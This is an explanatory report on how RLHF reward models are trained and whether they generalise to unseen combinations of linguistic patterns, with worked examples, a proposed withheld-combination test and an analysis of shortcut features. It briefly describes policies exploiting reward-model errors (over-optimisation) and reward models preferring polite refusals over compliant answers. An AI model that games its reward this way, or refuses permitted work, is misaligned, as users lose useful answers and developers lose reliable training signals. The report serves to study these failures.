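# Generalisation of reward models to unseen combinations of linguistic patterns

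## How a reward model is trained, and what counts as an unseen combination

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating the answer's quality. To train a language model, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and use a learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between them. Those choices cover only a limited range of language, so a reward model may rank answers well when they resemble the ones people compared but badly when they combine features of wording, format or tone that never occurred together in the comparisons.

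### Preference pairs

Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In many later datasets, a prompted language model labels the pairs instead of a person.

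Such a label is a judgment shaped by instructions, cultural context and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. An annotator may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

The example from here on is an invented pair of answers to the prompt "How much bleach do I need to get red wine out of a wool rug?" The question is based on a mistake, because household bleach damages wool. One answer explains this in a short paragraph and recommends cold water and blotting. The other recommends half a cup of bleach. The annotator prefers the first answer.

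### From an answer to a score

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, which can already predict text. The prompt and answer are joined into one sequence and split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information only from the tokens before it, and the last layer's output for a token is called its hidden state. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, which takes the score at this final token, usually an end-of-sequence marker, and discards the other outputs.

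In an ordinary language model, the hidden state goes into the language-model head, a layer with one output for every item in the vocabulary, which gives the probability of each possible next token. A reward model replaces this with a reward head, usually a single linear layer with one output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes this replacement. The same network can take either head. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) defines one version of its model with a scalar top layer for scoring, and another that differs only in having a top layer as wide as the vocabulary, for predicting text.

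Written out, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token, $w$ and $b$ are the reward head's weights, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the network. Suppose the hidden state had three numbers where a real one has thousands, that $w = (1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.8)$ and that $b = 0$. If the warning about bleach ends in the hidden state $(0.5,\ -1.2,\ 2.0)$, its score is $0.5 - 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5$. If the half-cup answer ends in $(0.1,\ -0.4,\ 0.75)$, its score is $0.1 - 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.5$. The gap between the two is 1.

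The reward head starts from random weights, while the network beneath it starts from the base model's pretrained weights. Training usually adjusts both, so the hidden states that the head takes as input also change. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the pairs, because more passes lead to overfitting.

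### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training signal comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns a score gap into a probability that the annotator chooses the first answer, by way of the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $y^+$ for the preferred and $y^-$ for the rejected answer, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

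| Score gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

At a gap of 0, the model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The loss is 0.313 for the bleach pair, which has a gap of 1. At a gap of 3 it is 0.049, and widening the gap further would reduce it only slightly. The last column gives the size of the loss's slope, which is one minus the probability. The slope is steepest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just correctly, so these pairs have the most influence on training.

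*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to both scores in a pair does not change the gap between them, or the loss, and the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, so a sound audit compares answers to the same prompt. The model can also lower the loss by scoring the preferred answer higher for any reason. A feature that merely accompanies the preferred answers (a shortcut) can work as well as the annotators' actual reason, so the score may not represent the aspects of an answer that annotators used on the sampled data, although the book describes it that way.

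### Two losses on the language-model head

The same preference pairs can also train a network through its language-model head. The probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the negative logarithm of that probability for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

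This term makes the preferred answer more likely and ignores the rejected one. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different form, $-\log\sigma(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x))$ with a constant $\beta$, so that the term combines with the preference loss in the same way as the alternatives the paper tests. This form also makes the preferred answer more likely, but the strength of its effect differs.

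Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers. It compares the network being trained with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Say $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the bleach warning by 5 and lowered that of the half-cup answer by 5. The expression in the large brackets is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and the loss is again 0.313. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as a score, although the network has no reward head. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes DPO as an implicit reward, whereas a network with a reward head is an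 explicit reward model.

### Patterns and their combinations

In this report, a linguistic pattern is any recurring property of text, such as a grammatical construction (the conditional), a register (legal English), a speech act (an apology) or a format (the numbered list). A combination of patterns is unseen when each pattern occurs somewhere in the preference data but no single prompt or answer contains all of them.

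The idea has long been studied as compositional generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) follows Schmidhuber in defining this as the ability to systematically recombine previously learned elements to map new inputs made of those elements to the correct output. The paper adds that this ability is hard to test in an ordinary language model, where input and output are both text and form is hard to separate from meaning. A reward model is easier to test because it takes in text and outputs a number.

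*PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) is a direct precedent from controlled text generation. The training examples on one news topic, such as sport, never included an instruction about length, while examples on the other topics did. The systems then had to write sports texts of a given length, and the experimenters repeated this with each topic in turn. One system lost little accuracy compared with training on the full data and another lost a great deal, so the missing combination did not by itself determine how well a system did.

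Under this definition, the tester has to decide how finely to divide the patterns and whether the correct ranking of a combination must follow from its parts. If the patterns are divided finely enough, every new answer is an unseen combination. Even a coarse list of 20 patterns has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and a dataset will seldom contain all of them. The second choice affects what a failure means. A warning is still good when numbered steps follow it, so a reward model that fails on that combination has failed to generalise. A joke and a condolence may each be welcome separately, but nobody could infer from those cases how annotators would rank an answer that contains both. A model that fails on that answer may only need more data.

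### Four shifts in one example

Suppose that in the preference data, corrections of mistaken questions are always a paragraph of prose, and numbered lists appear only in recipes and assembly instructions. Four quite different changes are then possible with the bleach prompt.

A prompt may reword a training question without changing its meaning, such as by asking how much bleach will remove a claret stain from a woollen carpet. The ranking of the answers should then stay the same. A prompt may also apply a familiar pattern to a new topic. For example, if the training data contain nothing medical, asking how many antibiotic tablets will clear a cold introduces a new topic but follows a pattern already in the data, in which the question has a mistaken premise and the answer corrects it in prose.

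A combination can be new even when the prompt is unchanged. One answer might warn against bleach and then give the cold-water treatment in numbered steps, while the other gives numbered steps for diluting half a cup of bleach. The training data includes both corrections and lists, but no pair shows how much a correction should count when the answer is a list. If the reward model has learned to treat a numbered list as a sign that the question was sound, it may score the second answer higher.

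Switching to a population with different preferences does not change the text. For example, given the same prompt and the same two acceptable answers, a one-line warning and a full explanation, the old annotators prefer the explanation and the new ones prefer the warning. A single score for each answer cannot match both groups' preferences.

Hupkes and colleagues write the data distribution as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input (here a prompt with its two answers) and $y$ is the label. Rewording, a new topic and a new combination all change $p(x)$, which is covariate shift. A different population changes $p(y \mid x)$, which is label shift. A change in both is called full shift.

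Most published tests of reward models don't separate these. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) comes closer than most. It trains on summaries of Reddit posts and tests on news summaries judged by the same labellers, and in a second test it keeps the prompts and changes which model wrote the answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) likewise varies the prompts, the answers or both. But news articles differ from Reddit posts in topic, register and construction all at once, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one combination. More recent work has moved towards larger shifts. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train on one preference dataset and test on another with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness, where prompts, answer styles, annotation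 protocols and labelling policies may all differ.

Reward models can lose more accuracy when the test preferences differ from the training preferences than when the text is unfamiliar. In 2022 Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at ranking pairs of responses by the other quality. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark for differing preferences, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items. The user's query includes the preference, so the reward model has at least some indication of which response to favour.

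### Unseen by whom

"Unseen" here means absent from the preference data. Pretraining may still have included thousands of texts that correct a mistake and then list the steps, and the base model's hidden states may represent such an answer well. Outsiders can rarely check, because developers of large models seldom publish their pretraining data, a problem Hupkes and colleagues raise about claims of novelty in general. They also observe that in fine-tuning experiments, researchers can still inspect how the fine-tuning data relate to the test data. For a reward model, the fine-tuning data are the preference pairs.

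*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the choice of training pairs matters even when the model's representations of text are fixed. Linear reward heads were trained on frozen hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets, and tested on the same set. Large score gaps alone did not explain which heads did well. How well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons also mattered. The experiment again varied whole datasets, which also differ in labelling policy, so it supports the importance of coverage but does not isolate the effect of combinations of patterns.

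### What the scores are for

In RLHF, a language model (the policy) is trained to increase the reward model's score, so high-scoring answers become more frequent, including those scored highly by mistake. A wrong score on a rare kind of answer can therefore matter a lot, whereas it would do little harm if the reward model only sorted finished text. The policy's answers also drift away from the ones annotators compared, towards text on which the reward model has been corrected least. The score can then keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

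As of 2026, the learned scalar score is one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers use automatic verifiers. For open-ended tasks, many have turned to rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as splitting quality into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before the results are combined into a single reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, describes replacing scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with a rubric-guided generative reward model, a language model that writes out its evaluation. The policy itself serves as this reward model. DeepSeek claims that this gives robust scores from few human annotations.

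*GLM-5* (2026) combines hand-written rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. According to the paper, outcome models give steady scores that take little compute, but a policy can exploit them more easily through superficial patterns. Generative models resist this better, but their scores vary more from one evaluation to the next. *RRC* (2026) reports that, on the same preference data, generative models ranked answers significantly better than scalar models but brought only marginal gains when their outputs served as scores in reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) still describes the scalar scorer trained on preference pairs as the standard design for models that take images as well as text.

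*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. A rubric reduces the opacity, but it still relies on another trained model to judge correctly whether the numbered steps about bleach meet the criterion "corrects the user's mistake".

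## Building a test that withholds combinations

Tests that withhold chosen combinations come from semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal statement of its meaning. Nobody controls which constructions occur together in ordinary text, but the designers of a semantic parsing dataset can generate every sentence from their own grammar. They then know which combinations the training set contains and can leave some out.

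### Gaps in a training set

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a dataset of this kind that much later work uses. It pairs English sentences with logical forms. The logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" lists a hedgehog, a cake and an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the food. In the 24,155 training examples, "hedgehog" only appears as a subject. The generalisation set uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". This set covers 21 such gaps, with 1,000 sentences for each. A separate in-distribution test has 3,000 sentences from the same source as the training data.

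Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network from scratch and counted an answer as correct only if the whole logical form matched. The networks got 96–99% of the in-distribution test right but only 16–35% of the generalisation set. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, did best on the generalisation set, at 35%. Accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

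Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but the two never occurred together in training. In one of the three structural gaps, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the generalisation set ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two involve clauses or prepositional phrases nested more deeply than in any training sentence. All the networks scored at or near zero on the structural cases. Accuracy on the lexical cases rose when Kim and Linzen supplied 100 examples of each withheld word instead of one, but a Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

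In the bleach example, the missing combination is a correction followed by numbered steps. This is closer to a structural gap than a lexical one because it combines a speech act with a format. The antibiotics question is closer to a lexical gap because it puts a new topic into a familiar pattern.

### What later models solved

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised the Transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81%. They changed the scaling of the input vectors and trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, whereas Kim and Linzen had stopped training once the loss on in-distribution validation data no longer improved. Turning off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code was enough to raise accuracy to 65%.

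That improvement did not extend to new structures. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) separated the results by type of gap. The model from Csordás and colleagues scored 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on each of the three structural ones. T5, a pretrained Transformer, scored 97% on the lexical cases and 0%, 0% and 9% on the structural ones. Because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model can fail on every new structure and still score 86% overall. Length does not fully explain the failures, since the sentences with a modified subject are no longer than the training sentences.

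Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews Transformers that have since done well on such datasets through changes to the architecture, additional training examples or meta-learning (training on many related tasks so that a network learns new ones more easily). Some of these successes don't extend to new structures. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning Transformer scored above 99% on the lexical cases of COGS but 0% on the structural ones. The paper uses RASP, a language for writing programs out of operations that a Transformer can perform, to argue that Transformers should be able to handle the structural cases but have difficulty learning to do so.

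One Transformer in Yao and Koller's comparison scored 100% on every case, but its developers had used a grammar to generate extra training examples that covered the combinations withheld from the original training set. These included more deeply nested examples, and the model still did not generalise beyond their depth.

The most recent figures come from SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS with 17 structural cases. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) reports scores of 40.6% for T5 and 40.1% for a LLaMA model. A parser with hand-written composition rules scored 70.8%, and Wei's own small network, which learns its rules, scored 67.3%. Wei took the T5 and LLaMA scores from the original SLOG paper, so they do not show how a 2026 language model would do.

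### Which combinations are hard

Models can handle some unseen combinations correctly. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, fine-tuned and tested four pretrained models on many splits of five semantic parsing datasets. All four models were right or all four were wrong on 75–87% of the test items, depending on the dataset, far more often than would happen by chance. An item's difficulty therefore depended mostly on the item and the training set, and much less on the model.

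Their explanation concerns small pieces of the output. A program in these datasets forms a tree of operations, and a local structure is a connected piece of that tree with two to four nodes. An item is hard if it contains a local structure that is missing from the training set, unless the training set contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar when they differ in a single symbol and the two symbols tend to occur next to the same neighbours. In symbols, the easiness of a program $p$ is

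$$\hat{e}(p) = \min_{s \in S(p)} \; \max_{s' \in S_{\text{train}}} \text{sim}(s, s'),$$

where $S(p)$ is the set of local structures in the program and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set in the training data. If a program has three local structures and their closest matches in training have similarities of 1, 1 and 0.2, its easiness is 0.2.

Bogin and colleagues measured how well this number separates the items that most models solved from those that most models failed, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best version of the rule scored between 78.4 and 93.3, depending on the dataset. Program length scored between 43 and 55, which is close to guessing.

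If the same holds for preference data, removing every correction with numbered steps may not make a hard test while similar corrections with bullet points remain in the training data. Bogin and colleagues built harder splits by holding out whole groups of similar structures, and accuracy was much lower than on splits from earlier methods.

### An analogy with reward models

None of these experiments involved a reward model, so their results apply to one only by analogy. A parser has to write out a long sequence without a mistake, and in Kim and Linzen's tests of deeper nesting, 90.3% of the errors were outputs that ended too early. A reward model cannot make that error because it returns one number. Yao and Koller found that a small classifier could recover sentence structure from the internal vectors of BART, another pretrained model, although the part of BART that writes the output did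 not use it. A reward head might or might not make better use of such information.

The scores are not comparable either. A parser that guesses scores almost zero, but a reward model that guesses is right on half of all pairs, and a score well below 50% would mean that it had learned the opposite of the annotators' preference. The grammar behind COGS also determines the correct answer for every sentence, whereas a preference label depends on a person. The COGS percentages therefore don't predict how well reward models will do, but the test design is still useful because it controls what was missing from training.

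### The procedure for preference data

The tester first chooses two patterns whose separate rankings predict how their combination should be ranked. In this example, the patterns are correcting a mistake in the question and giving numbered steps. If annotators prefer the correction when both answers are prose, they should also prefer it when both are lists. Having annotators compare a few dozen pairs will show whether they do.

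Next, the tester sorts every pair into a table by whether the question is mistaken and whether the answers are prose or numbered steps. Both answers in a pair should have the same format, or the format alone could predict the label. A classifier can do most of the sorting, but the tester needs to check for its mistakes by hand. If the classifier misses 5% of 2,000 corrections with numbered steps, 100 of them stay in the training set and the combination is no longer unseen. The tester needs to check prompts as well as answers, since a user may paste a text that contains both patterns.

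Deleting one cell would also make each pattern rarer and the training set smaller, and either change could lower accuracy. The tester can avoid both changes by moving pairs between cells. In this invented example, the two training sets contain the same total number of pairs and the same number with each pattern.

| Question and format of both answers | Control training set | Withheld training set | Test set |
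|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken question, prose | 4,000 | 5,500 | 500 |
| Mistaken question, numbered steps | 1,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Sound question, prose | 10,000 | 8,500 | 500 |
| Sound question, numbered steps | 4,500 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Both sets contain 5,500 mistaken questions and 6,000 pairs with numbered steps. In the withheld set, these two patterns never meet.

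Length and authorship need matching as well. If answers with numbered steps are longer than prose answers, a drop in accuracy may be due to length. If one language model wrote most of the lists, the reward model may be responding to that model's style. The two answers in a pair should therefore be about equally long and come from the same source, and the cells should have similar ranges of length and the same mix of sources.

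The tester then trains one reward model on each set, using the same base model and settings. The control model shows how hard the cell is for a model trained on it. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* used full-data training for the same purpose in its experiment with sports news and length instructions.

Suppose the model from the withheld set ranks 350 of the 500 test pairs in the missing cell correctly, which is 70%. The standard error of that figure is

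$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. This assumes 500 separate prompts. Ten rewordings of the bleach question count for much less than ten independent questions.

If the control model also gets 70%, the cell is hard for both models, and the missing combination does not explain the errors. If it gets 425 pairs right, or 85%, the gap is 15 points. Both models ranked the same pairs, so the uncertainty of the gap depends on the pairs where only one of them was right. If only the control is right on 100 pairs and only the other model is right on 25, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{125 - 75^2/500}\,/\,500$, again about 2 points. A gap of 15 points is then far too large to be due to chance in which pairs were in the test, though a gap of 2 points could easily be. Halving the standard error takes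 four times as many pairs.

Accuracy on the other three cells is a further check. The model trained without the combination saw more mistaken questions in prose than the control did. If it does worse than the control on those too, something other than the missing combination has gone wrong.

### Repeating the test

The standard error leaves out variation between training runs. If reward models varied by 6 points from seed to seed, as some of Kim and Linzen's networks did, the average of five runs would be uncertain by 2.7 points. A reward model starts from pretrained weights and may vary less than a network trained from scratch, but the tester has to train it several times to find out.

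The tester needs to withhold a second combination to choose when to stop training. On COGS, Csordás and colleagues found that versions of their model with generalisation accuracies of 62%, 78% and 80% all scored 100% on in-distribution validation data, so the validation scores were no help in choosing between them. If the tester chooses settings by their score on the test cell, that score is no longer an independent measurement. The tester could also withhold apologies in legal English, use them to choose the settings, and keep corrections with numbered steps for the final measurement.

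A single final cell is also weak evidence about unseen combinations in general. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six modelling approaches on 18 splits of semantic parsing data, most of which tested compositional generalisation, and compared the rankings. Rankings from two different splits had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.76 for runs of the same split with different seeds. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed their threshold for close agreement. Rankings agreed much better between splits of human-written data (0.54) than between splits of synthetic data (0.22). To support a broader claim than "this model fails on corrections with numbered steps", a tester should withhold several cells and use human-written text.

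An intermediate score may also be an average of complete success on some subtypes and complete failure on others. On one type of question in SLOG, Wei's system scored 41.4%. When Wei divided the 1,000 test sentences by grammatical structure, the system was right on all 414 sentences in six of the groups and wrong on all 586 in the other four. A reward model that scores 70% might likewise handle every question about quantities correctly and fail whenever the mistake concerns a cause. Such a clean split is unlikely in natural text, but breaking the results down by subtype requires no further testing.

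The test does not control for pretraining, which may have included the withheld combination. Both reward models start from the same base model, so the gap between them still measures the effect of the missing preference pairs. But if there is no gap, the tester cannot tell whether the model trained without those pairs learned to combine the two patterns from its other preference pairs or relied on what the base model learned in pretraining. This matters little to someone who only needs accurate scores.

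### What existing tests vary

A brief search found no study that withholds chosen combinations from preference data. Existing benchmarks mostly compare reward models that have already been trained, each on its own data, and they vary something other than which combinations are withheld.

RewardBench, which set the pattern for later benchmarks, scores a model by the share of fixed pairs it ranks correctly in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025), uses new prompts written by people and mostly presents one right answer among four. Low accuracy in an area may be due to new topics, unfamiliar wording or difficulty. Anyone with their own model's training pairs could sort the benchmark's items into cells and see which combinations are missing from the training data, but they would need a control model to know whether those gaps caused the errors.

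*RMGAP* (2026) varies combinations of style much more deliberately. It describes each answer on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence) with five levels each, which allows 3,125 profiles. Every item has four answers to the same task, and the profiles of any two differ by at least 8 steps in total. Language models wrote the answers and then a separate prompt to suit each one. In one item about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

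The best reward model ranked 69.97% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best result for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the profiles were probably new to some of the models, but nobody can tell which, because the benchmark does not control what the models trained on. Answer length also varies with style, particularly with conciseness and structural coherence. Still, the five scales would supply patterns for a test that withholds combinations. A tester could train a reward model on technical answers and on casual answers, leave casual technical ones out of the training data, and match the lengths.

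Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, look at hidden states instead of scores. They keep a reward model's weights fixed and train a small classifier on its final hidden state to predict a label, such as whether an answer is correct. They train a separate classifier for each of six properties (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). On the easier version, with two labels per property, the best model averaged 79.6%. A high score shows that the hidden state contains the information, though the reward head may not use it. Each classifier trains on thousands of examples with no combinations left out, so the benchmark does not test unseen ones. It would be easy to adapt, because five of the six properties come from one dataset that rates every answer on all five. For example, a classifier for correctness could train without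 any answers that are both long and wrong, then be tested on them.

Work on dialect comes closer to a single linguistic pattern. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) compared reward models on texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts lower than their mainstream counterparts. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but dialects differ in vocabulary, grammar and spelling all at once, and a dialect may be rare throughout the training pairs. Tests that reword benchmark items, such as reWordBench, and tests in other languages also change the text without controlling which patterns appeared together in training. To test for an unseen combination, a tester would keep African American Language common in the training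 pairs, for instance in everyday conversation, keep medical questions common in mainstream English, and leave out only medical questions in African American Language.

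## Finding out why the model fails on absent structures

If a reward model trained without corrections written as numbered steps ranks them worse than the control model does, the missing pairs mattered. But that gap doesn't show why the model failed. The preference data may fit the right ranking and the wrong one equally well (missing coverage). The model may rely on a shortcut, such as scoring numbered lists higher. Annotators may have labelled similar pairs inconsistently (label noise). Or fine-tuning may have damaged hidden states that represented such answers well in the base model. New pairs won't fix all of these problems, so the tester should find the cause before paying for more data.

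### Two features that always occur together

Take an invented reward model that uses only two features of an answer, polite wording ($p$) and compliance with the request ($c$). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

$$r = w_p\,p + w_c\,c.$$

Suppose every preferred answer in the training data is polite and compliant, and every rejected answer is a curt refusal. The score gap is then $w_p + w_c$ on every pair, and the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(w_p + w_c)$.

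The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, $w_p + w_c$. Setting $(w_p, w_c)$ to $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ or $(1.5, 1.5)$ gives a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049 in each case. But a test pair might compare a polite refusal, which scores $w_p$, with a curt answer that complies, which scores $w_c$. The refusal scores higher under $(3, 0)$, the compliant answer scores higher under $(0, 3)$, and the two tie under $(1.5, 1.5)$. Adding more training pairs of the same kind would not help, because all three settings would still have the same loss.

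In practice, the final weights depend on the learning algorithm. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which for a single pair is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's features. Here the difference is always $(1, 1)$, so weights that start at zero stay equal and both answers in the test pair get the same score.

If we record politeness as 2 instead of 1, the model can still produce the same scores as before by halving $w_p$. But the difference is now $(2, 1)$, so $w_p$ grows twice as fast as $w_c$. When the training gap reaches 3, the weights are $(1.2, 0.6)$, the polite refusal scores $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$, and the curt compliant answer scores 0.6.

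| Value recorded for "polite" | $w_p$ | $w_c$ | Score of polite refusal | Score of curt compliance | Predicted chance that annotators prefer the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.86 |

All three models fit the training data equally well. In a real reward model, pretraining sets these scales by determining how far the hidden state moves when an answer becomes more polite or more compliant. A reward model built on a base model that represents politeness strongly would tend to score the polite refusal higher. (Real training also changes the hidden states, which this example leaves out.) Training on pairs in which annotators prefer the curt compliant answer to the polite refusal would settle which one scores higher, because their feature difference of $(-2, 1)$ pushes $w_p$ down and $w_c$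 up.

### Adding up the parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed the general problem for kernel models, in which gradient descent trains a linear layer on top of a fixed representation. A reward head trained on frozen hidden states has this form. They assumed that every input consists of components, such as a colour and a shape, and that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data.

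They proved that such a model scores an unseen pair of components by adding one value for each component. For a pair that occurred in training, it can also add a value for that specific pair. By this account, a reward model could correctly rank corrections that contain numbered steps if the value of correcting and the value of giving steps add up. It could not learn that a joke spoils a condolence from training examples that never combine the two.

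Even when the correct output is the sum of the parts' values, the model can get it wrong for unseen combinations. In one of their examples, the target is the sum of two numbers and every training input contains a zero. The model fits the training inputs but, by their formula, gives unseen pairs only two-thirds of the right value, because it has put some of the weight on specific training pairs. They call this a memorisation leak. If this happened in a reward model, an unfamiliar answer that should score 3 would score 2 and rank below a familiar answer correctly scored at 2.5. The scores of two unfamiliar answers would shrink by the same factor, so their order would stay the same.

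In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer for two-thirds of the training data. Depending on the representation, kernel models got either all the unseen combinations right or all wrong, and the ones that failed relied heavily on the context. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained three kinds of deep image network on versions of the task, which scored below chance on the hardest version and above chance on the two easier ones. They did not test language models, so the theory offers a possible explanation for reward model failures but no direct evidence.

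### Why more data may not remove a shortcut

*DynaCF* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts in reward models as surface features such as length, formatting and confident wording. A shortcut can be as small as a single token. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides an answer's features into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which don't. Drawing on earlier theory, it gives two reasons why DPO comes to rely on spurious features.

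One possibility is that preferred answers have more of the feature on average, as with politeness in the example above. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), training picks up such a difference from the first gradient step.

The other reason, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, requires no average difference. Suppose that in half of the pairs the preferred answer is 3 units better in substance and 1 unit more polite, and in the other half it is 1 unit better in substance and 1 unit less polite. The politeness differences cancel, so politeness gets no weight in the first step. Once the weight on substance reaches 1, the score gaps are 3 and 1, and the pressure to widen them is 0.047 and 0.269 respectively. The pairs with the smaller gap now dominate, and their preferred answers are less polite, so the model starts to penalise politeness. With enough training, a unit of politeness lowers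 an answer's score as much as a unit of substance raises it, even though annotators judged only substance.

Both effects come from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove them. *Style-Debiased DPO* adds that cancelling the average difference doesn't remove the leakage. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward learning for robots. As the number of preference queries rose from 200 to 2,000, the baseline methods improved slightly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to growing reliance on spurious features.

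Moya and colleagues use the term "ties" for pairs of answers that have the same substance but differ on the surface. Their theory covers DPO with a simplified policy, but a tester can score ties with any reward model and check directly whether the score gap is zero, as it should be. For the bleach question, the tester could write the same warning once as prose and once as numbered steps. If the steps score much higher, format alone moves the score. The annotators may really prefer steps, in which case the model isn't taking a shortcut, so the tester should also ask them to compare the two versions.

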